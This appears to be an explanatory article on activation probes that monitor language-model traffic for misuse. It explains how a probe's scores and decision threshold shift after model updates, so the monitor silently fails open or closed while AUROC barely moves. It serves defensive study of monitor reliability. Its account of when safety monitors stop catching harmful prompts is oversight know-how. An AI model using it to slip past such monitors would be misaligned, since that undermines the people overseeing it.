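# How reused probes degrade unnoticed: shifted scores and stale decision thresholds after fine-tuning

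## What is carried over when a probe is reused on an updated model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity and predicts something about the input, such as whether a user is asking for help with a cyberattack. Researchers first built probes to find out what information a model holds and at which stage of its processing. AI companies now also use them to monitor live traffic, because a probe adds almost no computation to that of the model it reads. In such a monitor, the probe gives each input a score, and the system flags inputs that score at or above a decision threshold. Developers fit both the probe and the threshold to one particular model. When a successor replaces that model, it is easy to leave both in place because the old probe will often still run and produce scores. The monitor may then flag a very different share of inputs than its developers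 intended.

### Activations, layers and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, typically a few thousand long. These numbers are called activations, or hidden states. Later layers use them to predict the next token, and simple classifiers can often use them to detect properties of the text.

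Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or decline harmful requests. It changes the parameters that turn one layer's activations into the next layer's, so the same prompt produces somewhat different activations afterwards. Later steps of a developer's own training and new public releases are also updates, and they pose the same problem for a probe.

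### Building a linear probe

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, used a standard recipe to build probes on public models and measure what happens when the model changes. They collected 4,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half benign, and ran each through the model. At a given layer, they averaged the activations over the prompt's tokens to get one vector *h* per prompt.

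Some entries of *h* vary over a wide range and others hardly at all, so the researchers next standardised each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed over the training prompts. The result is the standardised activation *z*.

Logistic regression then finds a weight vector *w*, with one weight per entry of *z*, and an intercept *b*. The score is

s = w·z + b,

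that is, each entry of *z* times its weight, summed, plus the intercept. Fitting makes *s* high for harmful prompts and low for benign ones. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), turns the score into a number between 0 and 1 that one can read as an estimated probability of harm. Since a vector with thousands of entries can easily memorise a few thousand prompts, Shire and Kim also penalised large weights.

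A toy probe with two activations shows the arithmetic. Suppose a prompt gives *h* = (5.0, 0.5), the training means are (2.0, 1.0) and the standard deviations are (2.0, 1.0). Standardizing gives *z* = (1.5, −0.5). With *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the sigmoid gives 0.82.

Shire and Kim chose the layer and the strength of the penalty using only the old model. For every second layer and each of eight penalty strengths, they held out a fifth of the prompts and fitted the probe on the remaining 3,200, repeating this with five random splits. They kept the combination that best separated the held-out harmful prompts from the benign ones.

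Probes built for production are often more elaborate. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) tests probes that weight some tokens more than others or take the highest value over short windows of text, because a plain average dilutes a short harmful passage in a very long prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), from Anthropic, describes a probe that joins the activations of all layers into one long vector and updates its score as the model writes each token. These probes also produce a score that the system compares with a threshold.

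### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 benign prompts that had not been used to train the probe. They set the threshold at about the tenth-highest score, so that ten of the prompts, or 1%, reach it. (If scores are tied, the threshold is the lowest score that at most 1% of the prompts reach.) Harmful prompts aren't used to set the threshold, so this method doesn't control what share of them the probe catches.

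The threshold is noisy because only a handful of high-scoring prompts determine it. If the prompts are a random sample, the true false-positive rate of a threshold set on 1,000 of them varies around 1% with a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. To deal with this, Shire and Kim split the benign prompts 1,000 times into one set for choosing the threshold and another for testing it, and averaged the results. In a second series they used 5,000 prompts and a threshold near the fiftieth-highest score, which reduces the standard deviation to about 0.14 points. A doubling of the rate after an update is therefore hard to explain by an unlucky draw.

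Developers also use other rules to set thresholds. Kramár and colleagues picked the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, giving false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of missed attacks. To compare classifiers, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues chose thresholds at which the classifiers refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Whichever rule a developer uses, the threshold is a fixed number on the scale of one model's scores.

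### Measuring what the probe does

Suppose the finished probe screens 1,000 benign and 200 harmful test prompts, and flags 10 of the benign ones and 140 of the harmful ones.

The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the probe flags, here 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, here 140 out of 200, or 70%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful prompts that it misses, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The operating point is the pair of false-positive and true-positive rates at the threshold in use, here 1% and 70%.

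The base rate is the share of all inputs that are harmful, and it strongly affects what share of the flags are correct. In this test set it is 200 out of 1,200, about 17%. Harmful inputs usually make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) balanced their test set so that exactly half the examples belonged to the class they wanted to detect. If 10 in every 10,000 real prompts are harmful, the base rate is 0.1%.

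AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a probe ranks inputs, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random benign one. For example, if two harmful prompts score 3.1 and 0.9 and three benign prompts score 1.4, 0.2 and −0.6, there are six harmful–benign pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except 0.9 and 1.4, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random scores would give 0.5.

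A probe with a good AUROC can still have a modest detection rate. Shire and Kim's probe on the base version of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.909 before any update, but at its 1% threshold it caught only 37% of harmful prompts. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, treated ordinary AUROC as an unreliable guide to performance at the low false-positive rates that matter in production. It used a variant that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

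### What stays and what changes

A probe reused unchanged keeps everything fitted on the old model: the weights *w*, the intercept *b*, the means and standard deviations for standardising, the choice of layer, and the threshold. The activations change because they now come from the new model.

Suppose the toy probe above has a threshold of 2.0. The prompt scored 1.5 on the old model, so the system let it through. After an update, the same prompt's first activation rises from 5.0 to 6.0. The frozen probe still subtracts the old mean and divides by the old standard deviation, so the standardized activation rises from 1.5 to 2.0 and the score rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The system now flags the prompt, although neither the prompt nor the probe has changed. If every other prompt's score also rose by one point, the ranking would stay the same.

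A probe can be reused only when the old and new activations have the same length, since *w* has one weight for each entry. Shire and Kim had to leave out the step from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 for this reason. Such a mismatch does little harm, because the probe will not run and somebody has to build a new one. An update that keeps the model's dimensions is more worrying, because the old probe still runs without raising an error.

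An update can also change the text that reaches the model. Chat models wrap each user message in a template, and some add default instructions in front of it. In three of the nine updates in Shire and Kim's second series, the template or default text changed along with the weights, and their measurements do not separate the two effects. This hardly matters to a deployer, since both changes arrive in the same release and both shift the activations.

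### Why anyone would keep the old probe

Developers like probes because they take little compute to run. The model computes its activations anyway, so the only extra work is a weighted sum. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues estimated that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues estimated that probes use about a million times less compute than comparable language-model monitors.

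Reusing a probe avoids the work of refitting it. For a refit, someone has to run the labelled prompts through the new model, fit the probe again, choose a layer and set a threshold. The labels can be expensive, and in the Gemini study cybersecurity specialists curated and labelled both the short attack prompts and the benign requests that resemble attacks. Training can be expensive too. Kramár and colleagues trained each kind of probe from 100 random starting points, and training directly on very long prompts multiplied the cost by 22.

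Releases also come quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a probe screening all traffic for cyber misuse, and Fable 5.1 followed later that year. An organisation that builds on another company's model does not choose the release dates. Shire and Kim assume a deployer in this position, who has the new model, the stored benign prompts with their old scores, and a stream of unlabelled traffic, but gets no new labels and does not know what data went into the update.

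The case for reuse is much weaker for a developer that trains both the model and the monitor. A developer that has kept the labelled prompts can refit a linear probe quickly, and it can generate many of those prompts by machine, as Anthropic did for the roughly 70,000 in its 2025 study. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run improved the probe. Unchanged reuse is therefore most plausible where labels are unavailable, or where nobody has noticed that the probe needs work after an update.

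### Probes as monitors at AI developers

The 2025 Anthropic study, a research proposal, examined whether probes on a model's existing activations could replace part of a compute-intensive separate classifier for detecting requests for information on biological weapons. In the best low-compute option, a probe passes everything that scores above a threshold to a stronger classifier and treats the rest as harmless. This two-stage setup cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. The study did not test the probes against attackers targeting them, and it did not replace the underlying model.

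Two-stage designs suit probes because a probe is seldom accurate enough to justify blocking users on its own. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes conversations (those where a model's answer could do serious harm) at a 1% false-positive rate, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. A first-stage probe can use a looser threshold, since a false alarm only sends the conversation to a second, more expensive classifier. If the probe's scores rise after an update, more traffic goes to that classifier, and someone will probably notice the higher bill. If scores fall, harmful conversations may never reach the second stage, with no increase in spending to alert anyone.

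By January 2026, both Google and Anthropic had described probes in or near production. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied probes that detect cyber-offensive prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and wrote that their findings had informed the deployment of misuse probes in public versions of Gemini. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, a trial on real traffic that lasted a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

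The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's report on the model's safety testing, describes the same arrangement in a released product: a probe on the model's activations screens all traffic and escalates what it flags as cyber-related. Anthropic does not say in the card whether it carried the probe over from Fable 5 or trained a new one. But it changed what the safeguards allow between the two releases and expected far fewer false alarms, which suggests that it refitted or reset at least part of the system.

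Neither the 2025 Anthropic study nor the Gemini study shows a deployed probe failing because its underlying model changed. Kramár and colleagues report failures caused by new kinds of input, such as very long prompts, on a model that stayed the same. Shire and Kim assume that the model is replaced while the probe and threshold stay fixed, and they make no claim about any deployed system.

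## Ranking, operating point and probability calibration are different properties

Whether a reused probe still works after an update depends on which property is checked. The probe can still score harmful prompts higher than benign ones but flag the wrong share of each. It can also flag the right share of each while giving probabilities that are far off.

Ranking concerns order alone. Write S⁺ for the score of a random harmful input and S⁻ for the score of a random benign one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the formula for AUROC with ties included:

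AUROC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻).

The operating point at a threshold *T* is the pair P(S⁻ ≥ T) and P(S⁺ ≥ T). Each rate depends on how the scores of one class compare with a fixed threshold, whereas AUROC depends on how the scores of the two classes compare with each other.

A probe's sigmoid outputs are perfectly calibrated as probabilities if, for every value *p* between 0 and 1, a share *p* of the inputs given probability *p* are harmful. In symbols, E[Y | f(X)] = f(X), where f(X) is the probability given to input X, and Y is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a benign one. Unlike ranking and the operating point, probability calibration also depends on the base rate.

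Researchers also use "calibration" to mean setting a threshold, which causes some confusion. Shire and Kim call a frozen probe calibrated when it has the intended operating point, and they say explicitly that they aren't referring to its probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful scores follow one with mean 3 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.326 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. This threshold is 0.674 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the probe misses a quarter of harmful prompts and detects 75%. The AUROC is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random benign one. The difference between their scores has mean 3 and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(3/√2) = 0.983, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

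The table shows the effect of updates that change the scores while the threshold stays at 2.326. The last column gives the detection rate with a new threshold, set so that 1% of the updated benign scores reach it.

| Effect of the update | AUROC | False positives at 2.326 | Detection at 2.326 | Detection at a new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.983 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
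| Every score rises by 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| Every score doubles | 0.983 | 12% | 97% | 75% |
| Only harmful scores fall by 1 | 0.921 | 1% | 37% | 37% |

When every score falls by 1, the probe fails open, missing 63% of harmful prompts instead of 25%. False alarms also become more than twenty times rarer, which an operator could easily mistake for an improvement. When every score rises by 1, the probe fails closed, and benign users set off nine times as many alarms. Detection improves to 95%, so the update would look helpful in a test that used only harmful prompts.

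### Why AUROC does not change

The proof takes two lines. Suppose an update turns each score *s* into g(s), where g is any strictly increasing function.

1. For any two inputs, g(S⁺) > g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ > S⁻, and g(S⁺) = g(S⁻) exactly when S⁺ = S⁻.
2. Both probabilities in the AUROC formula therefore keep their values, and so does AUROC.

Adding a constant, multiplying by a positive number and applying the sigmoid are all strictly increasing functions, so they don't change the ROC curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. Any measure computed from that curve is also unchanged, including the low-false-positive variant of AUROC in Anthropic's 2025 study.

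The operating point does change, because g(s) ≥ T exactly when s ≥ g⁻¹(T). If every score rises by 1, keeping the threshold at 2.326 has the same effect as lowering it to 1.326 on the old model. The probe moves to an unintended point on its old ROC curve. Changing the threshold from T to g(T) restores the original operating point exactly.

No real update applies a single function to every score. Some prompts' scores move further than others, and some prompts swap places in the ranking. AUROC can stay the same even if the ranking changes, because swaps in opposite directions can cancel out. But if most of the movement is common to all prompts, the result is close to the example. Shire and Kim measured updates to public models where this happened.

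AUROC can also fall while a probe's decisions stay the same. Suppose an update randomly shuffles only the scores below the threshold of 2.326. The probe flags the same prompts as before, but AUROC falls from 0.983 to about 0.87, because a harmful prompt below the threshold now outscores a benign one there only half the time. A team that dropped the probe for its lower AUROC would lose a monitor that still made the same decisions. Gao reports a related case from an exploratory analysis, in which AUROC fell while the monitor became more useful at a 10% false-alarm budget.

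### Recall at 1% false positives says nothing about the old threshold

Because AUROC averages over thresholds nobody would use, researchers often also report recall (the true-positive rate) at a 1% false-positive rate. After an update, this figure usually doesn't measure the operating point, although it appears to.

To compute recall at a 1% false-positive rate, a researcher runs the test prompts through the updated model, sets a new threshold that 1% of the benign scores reach, and finds the share of harmful prompts that score at or above it. The false-positive rate is therefore fixed by the choice of threshold. In the table, this recall stays at 75% through both shifts and the doubling, although the false-positive rate at the old threshold ranges from 0.04% to 12%. This recall is a point on the ROC curve, so it measures ranking, but only relative to the highest benign scores.

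Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, shows this in a large benchmark. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after twelve kinds of update, including fine-tuning and quantisation (storing a model's weights at lower precision). Duan mainly measured the change in AUROC, but also recorded recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median change was −0.024 in AUROC and −10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate.

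The recall figure shows that harmful prompts now rank lower relative to the highest-scoring benign ones, and that this decline was much larger than the AUROC figure suggests. But we can't tell from either figure whether the old threshold would now flag 0.1% or 10% of benign prompts. Shire and Kim note that Duan gives no false-positive rate at a frozen threshold.

The missing measurement would have taken almost no extra work. The researcher could have used the same scores from the same run and counted the prompts at or above the old threshold instead of choosing a new one. A reader who sees "recall at 1%" in a paper on model updates should check which model's scores were used to set the threshold.

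### A shifted score and a weakened signal

Two rows of the table show detection falling to 37%. In one, every score fell by 1, and a new threshold of 1.326 restores both the 1% false-positive rate and the 75% detection rate. In the other, only the harmful scores fell, so the probe separates the two classes less well, which a new threshold can't fix. The original threshold still gives 1% false positives, and no threshold with that false-positive rate detects more than 37%.

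Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, tested this difference on constructed data, with 1,200 examples of 64 artificial activations each and a known disturbance. Adding a large constant to the scores left AUROC at 0.8037, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55.0%, not far above guessing. Refitting only the threshold raised accuracy to 71.9%, recovering 91% of the loss. Refitting the threshold on undisturbed scores also gives 71.9%, so the shift didn't cause the remaining 9%.

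Varshney then weakened the signal by shrinking the activations only along one direction that carried much of it. Other variation that affects the score kept its full size and so obscured more of the signal. Shrinking every score by the same factor would have left AUROC unchanged, because that is a strictly increasing change.

With the signal at 60% of its strength, AUROC fell to 0.759 and accuracy to 67.5%. At 30%, they fell to 0.670 and 57.9%. Refitting the threshold recovered only 17% and 37%, respectively, of the accuracy that retraining the probe would have restored. When Varshney combined the milder reduction with a shift, refitting recovered 43%.

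Neither AUROC nor accuracy at the old threshold is enough to distinguish these cases. A drop in AUROC rules out a pure shift but doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy a new threshold would recover. Varshney recommends regressing the new scores on the old ones for the same inputs. The slope was 1.000 after the shifts, and 0.686 and 0.451 after the two weakenings.

Varshney chose the disturbances, so the test shows what each kind of damage does, but not how often a real update causes it. It also explains why resetting the threshold is good advice in one case but not in another.

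### Near-perfect ranking with a poor threshold

A gap between ranking and operating point can appear without a model update, whenever a threshold is applied to inputs that score differently from those used to set it. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a case of this with probes that predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question.

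One experiment used factual questions about short scenarios. Each scenario was given either a sentence that answers the question or an irrelevant sentence, and both versions had the same number of tokens. The probes had been trained to distinguish passages with the answering sentence from passages with nothing added, so passages with an irrelevant sentence were a new kind of negative example. The language models stayed the same.

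Within each scenario, the probes ranked answering sentences above irrelevant ones with an AUROC that rounds to 1.000. But with the threshold that had worked best on the training examples, their balanced accuracy was only 0.638 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.589 on Gemma-2-9B-it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares classified correctly in the two classes, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers then chose a new threshold on half of the test scenarios and tested it on the other half, which raised these figures to 0.898 and 0.920 without changing the probes' weights.

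The AUROC here compares sentences only within the same scenario. Suppose the answering and irrelevant sentences score 3 and 2 in one scenario, and 1 and 0 in another. AUROC is 1 in each. When the four scores are pooled, the answering sentence that scores 1 ranks below the irrelevant sentence that scores 2, so AUROC is 0.75 and no single threshold separates the classes. Such variation between scenarios may be why the new thresholds still left errors, and Zhang and colleagues say that their result doesn't establish accurate pooled ranking. The task was also easy to solve from surface wording. Even so, moving the threshold alone produced the increase from about 0.6 to about 0.9.

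Gao also found that thresholds missed their targets in monitors for AI agents, again without any change to the models. On AgentDojo, a test in which an agent encounters malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output, thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% and 20.0% for two monitors. Gao labels the AgentDojo data insufficient because it had only 38 unsafe cases and the plan required 40, so the exact rates deserve less weight than how far they were from the target.

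### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of probability calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define it as

ECE = E | E[Y | f(X)] − f(X) |,

the average absolute gap between the probability a model gives and the true frequency among inputs given that probability. In practice, researchers sort inputs into bins by their probabilities, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin they compare the average probability with the share of harmful inputs, and then average the gaps, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin.

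A well-calibrated probe can still rank inputs poorly and have no useful threshold. For example, a probe that gives every input a probability equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But its AUROC is 0.5, and at any threshold it flags either every input or none.

A threshold can also keep working when the probe is poorly calibrated. In the Gaussian example with equally many harmful and benign prompts, the correct probability for a score *s* is the sigmoid of 3s − 4.5. Suppose an update triples every score's distance from the threshold of 2.326. The probe still flags the same prompts and ranks all prompts in the same order, so neither the operating point nor AUROC changes. But a prompt that scored 1.5 before the update has a 50% chance of being harmful, and the same formula now gives it 0.7%. ECE rises from 0 to about 0.08.

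Probes often rank examples usefully but give poor probabilities. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on four open models to predict whether a medical answer is correct. On textbook-style questions, AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.80. Across the four models and four writing styles, the mean ECE was 0.341, while the conventional limit for good calibration is 0.05.

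Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to probabilities on labelled examples, cut this to 0.135. It leaves AUROC unchanged as long as the fitted curve rises. It also changes the scale of the probe's output, so a developer who adds it has to convert the threshold too, or the operating point would move.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect answers in each writing style. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. Some of that spread is probably noise, because each style had only 200 test items, but a cutoff of 0.5 may still work poorly on another kind of text.

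### How a low average hides errors at the threshold

A probe can have a small ECE and still be badly calibrated at its decision threshold. Suppose a probe gives 900 inputs a probability of 0.1, and 90 of them are harmful, which matches the predicted rate. It gives another 100 inputs a probability of 0.9, but only 60 of those are harmful. The gaps are 0 and 0.3, so ECE is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, which is under the 0.05 limit. If the threshold is 0.9, the probe flags only the second group, and 40% of the flags are wrong instead of the expected 10%.

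Rossellini and colleagues give the general bound for a related measure, which is calculated over ranges of probabilities and never exceeds ECE. If this measure equals δ and a range contains a share *q* of all inputs, the average error within that range can be as large as δ/q. With an ECE of 0.01, a range around the threshold that holds 2% of inputs could have an average error of 0.5. If a monitor is set to flag about 1% of traffic, all its flags fall within a range of about that size.

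They also prove a bound for an operator who flags every input with a probability of at least τ, where a false alarm has a loss of τ and a miss has a loss of 1 − τ. No other rule for turning the probe's probabilities into decisions could lower the average loss per input by more than the ECE. This is a strong guarantee when the predicted event is common. But if one input in 1,000 is harmful, missing all of them adds less than 0.001 to the average loss, so an ECE of 0.01 guarantees almost nothing about detection.

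*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) measured a case of this kind with detectors that read text instead of activations. The larger version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 on a set of 60 attacks hidden in documents and 778 harmless documents. On the 60 attacks alone, the error was 0.907. The attacks made up 7% of the inputs, so even the worst probabilities for them could add no more than about 0.07 to the overall ECE. Biswas proves that, in general, *m* confident misses among *N* inputs add at most *m/N* to ECE, and this bound shrinks towards zero as attacks become rarer.

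The ECE of 0.907 on the attacks-only set shows that the detector gave real attacks an average probability of only about 9%, which no one would expect from the overall ECE of 0.062. It isn't evidence of miscalibration by itself. Every input in that set is harmful, so any probability below 1 counts as an error, and even a perfectly calibrated detector would score above zero.

ECE also does not measure the direction of an error. In the Gaussian example, raising or lowering every score by 1 increases ECE from 0 to about 0.16. An operator who tracked only ECE would see that something had changed, but not whether the probe was now producing nine times as many false alarms or missing 63% of harmful prompts.

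## What happens to a frozen threshold when the model is updated

Shire and Kim measured how 16 updates between public open-weight models changed the operating point of a frozen probe. The false positive rate at least doubled in half of the updates, with the largest rise from 1% to 15%. In one update it fell by about 95%, but the number of harmful prompts the probe missed more than doubled. AUROC hardly changed in any of the 16 updates.

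### The experiment

Six of the updates turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an instruct model, which answers requests. One replaces the base model Llama-3-8B with its successor, Llama-3.1-8B. Four replace an instruct model with its next release. The other five are single training steps of OLMo-2 and Tulu-3, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the intermediate versions.

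Shire and Kim tested the updates in two phases. The first covered the six base-to-instruct updates and the Llama base update, using prompts from Aegis 2.0, a labelled safety dataset from Nvidia. For two of these updates, they repeated the test on a second dataset, WildGuardMix. The second phase covered the nine other updates and used only WildGuardMix. Every model received the bare prompt in the first phase, but in the second, instruct models received it inside their chat template, and the probe averaged over only the tokens of the user's message.

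There are 18 cells, each a combination of an update and a dataset. For each of five probes and 1,000 redraws of the benign prompts, the researchers divided the false-positive rate after the update by the rate before it, using the same test prompts, and averaged the ratios. The first phase used 2,000 benign and 2,000 harmful test prompts, and the second used 6,000 benign and 4,000 harmful ones.

A cell fails closed if its average ratio is 2 or more and fails open if it is 0.5 or less. Shire and Kim chose these cut-offs after the first scores existed, so the resulting count describes their sample and doesn't test a prediction.

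They also ran the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics chip to check whether a change of hardware could produce such ratios. At all 17 layers they examined, the ratio stayed between 0.9995 and 1.0029.

### Ten cells fail closed and one fails open

At the 1% target, the frozen threshold failed closed in ten of the 18 cells, producing extra false alarms. It failed open in one, with a sharp rise in misses, and stayed within bounds in seven. When each update is counted once, even if it ran on both datasets, the threshold failed closed after eight updates, failed open after one and stayed within bounds after seven.

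The table shows 13 of the cells. Each ratio is the false-positive rate after the update divided by the rate before it. Detection is the true-positive rate at the 1% threshold.

| Update | Dataset | Ratio, 1% target | Ratio, 5% target | Detection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | Aegis | 17.4 | 5.2 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | Aegis | 6.8 | 3.0 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
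| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | Aegis | 3.2 | 1.8 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | Aegis | 1.6 | 1.2 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | WildGuardMix | 0.055 | 0.11 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 1.6 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.03 | 0.70 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 0.979 → 0.975 |
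| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 3.7 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.05 | 1.01 | 82.9% → 83.7% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 1.06 | 1.05 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.78 | 0.63 | 82.5% → 77.8% | 0.987 → 0.986 |
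| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.91 | 0.90 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |

The largest change came from updating the base version of Mistral-7B v0.1 to its instruct version. On Aegis prompts, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a monitor screening a million benign prompts would raise about 151,000 false alarms instead of about 10,000. (The ratio in the table is 17.4 rather than 15 because it averages the ratios of the separate redraws.) On WildGuardMix, the same update multiplied false positives by 9.5, so the size of the increase depends considerably on the dataset.

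Detection rose in all ten cells that failed closed, and doubled in the Mistral cell on Aegis. This matches the worked example in which every score rises by 1. An operator could probably have detected nearly as much on the old model by lowering the threshold, so the extra detection isn't really a gain.

Four of the ten cells, all involving Llama models, are borderline. In each, the average ratio is between 2.1 and 2.4, and the range covering the middle 95% of redraws includes 2. In the other six, that whole range is above 2.

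Shire and Kim also applied a stricter test to the seven Aegis updates. They checked whether the frozen threshold missed its target by reliably more after the update than it had on the old model. Even on the old model, random sampling of benign prompts causes some error. At the 1% target, only the Mistral and Gemma-2 updates showed such an increase. The evidence for a harmful shift is therefore much stronger for those two than for an update that roughly doubled the rate.

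Detection can also change while the false-positive rate stays within bounds, because those bounds apply only to benign prompts. Between Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the false-positive rate hardly changed, but the detection rate fell by almost five percentage points.

The choice of layer also matters, because two teams monitoring the same model at different layers could see quite different effects from the same update. Shire and Kim used the layer that worked best on the old model, but they measured the others too. In every first-phase cell, including the Qwen2.5 one that stayed within bounds, at least one layer had a ratio above 3, and the highest ratio at any layer was 54. An update outside the main sample, from the Mistral-7B v0.1 base model to the v0.2 base model, had a ratio of 1.01 at the chosen layer and 2.9 at the worst one.

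A more flexible probe had the same problem. With a small neural network reading the same activations, false positives at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase cells, compared with eight for the linear probe.

### The update that failed open

The release of Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 moved the scores in the other direction. The false-positive rate dropped to about a twentieth of its old value, and the share of harmful prompts the probe detected fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC fell by only 0.004, less than in the Mistral update that failed closed.

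The chat format was the same before and after, so it can't be the cause. The release did change two settings, a constant in how the model encodes token positions and a limit on how many earlier tokens each token can draw on. These probably aren't the cause by themselves, because the v0.1 and v0.2 base models differ in the same two settings, and their ratio at the chosen layer was 1.01. That comparison used another dataset and prompts without a chat template, so it isn't decisive, but it makes the new instruction training the more likely explanation.

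This is the only cell that failed open, so it can't show how often updates cause this failure. *Frozen input-harm probes under compression* (2026), an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR, provides some evidence from a different kind of change. Shire and Kim, the source for this account, say the submission keeps a probe for harmful prompts fixed while compressing the model. One method, 2:4 pruning, sets two of every four weights to zero so that the model runs faster. The share of prompts flagged at a fixed threshold then falls, and so does detection.

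Shire and Kim give no figures for the size of that fall, so it's unclear whether it would count as failing open by their cut-offs. Still, an operator may prune its own model purely to save money, without thinking of the result as a new model. The submission also finds that a probe can keep its AUROC on a compressed model that no longer reliably refuses harmful requests. Detection could then fall just when the model had become less safe.

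### Most of the movement comes with the first training step

OLMo-2's developer published the base model and the model produced by each later training stage, which makes it possible to see when the threshold moves. The stages are, in order, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Shire and Kim fitted a new probe and threshold before each stage, so each row of the table shows the effect of one stage alone.

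The SFT stage multiplied false positives by 5.9. The next two stages multiplied them by 1.05 and 1.06, and detection changed by less than a percentage point in each. In Tulu-3, the two stages after SFT also stayed within bounds, although the DPO stage lowered detection from 82.5% to 77.8%.

The input format may account for part of the large change at the SFT stage, because the base model received plain text and the SFT model received text in its chat template. But the format can't fully explain the change between the base model and the finished one. In the first phase, both of these OLMo-2 versions received plain text from Aegis, and false positives still rose 3.1-fold.

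*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in the same four versions of OLMo-2, using probes for information the model must track within a prompt. Probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at the SFT stage and then levelled off. Because the study probed a different property and didn't measure thresholds, it supports only the general point that the first stage changes what a probe can decode far more than the later stages do.

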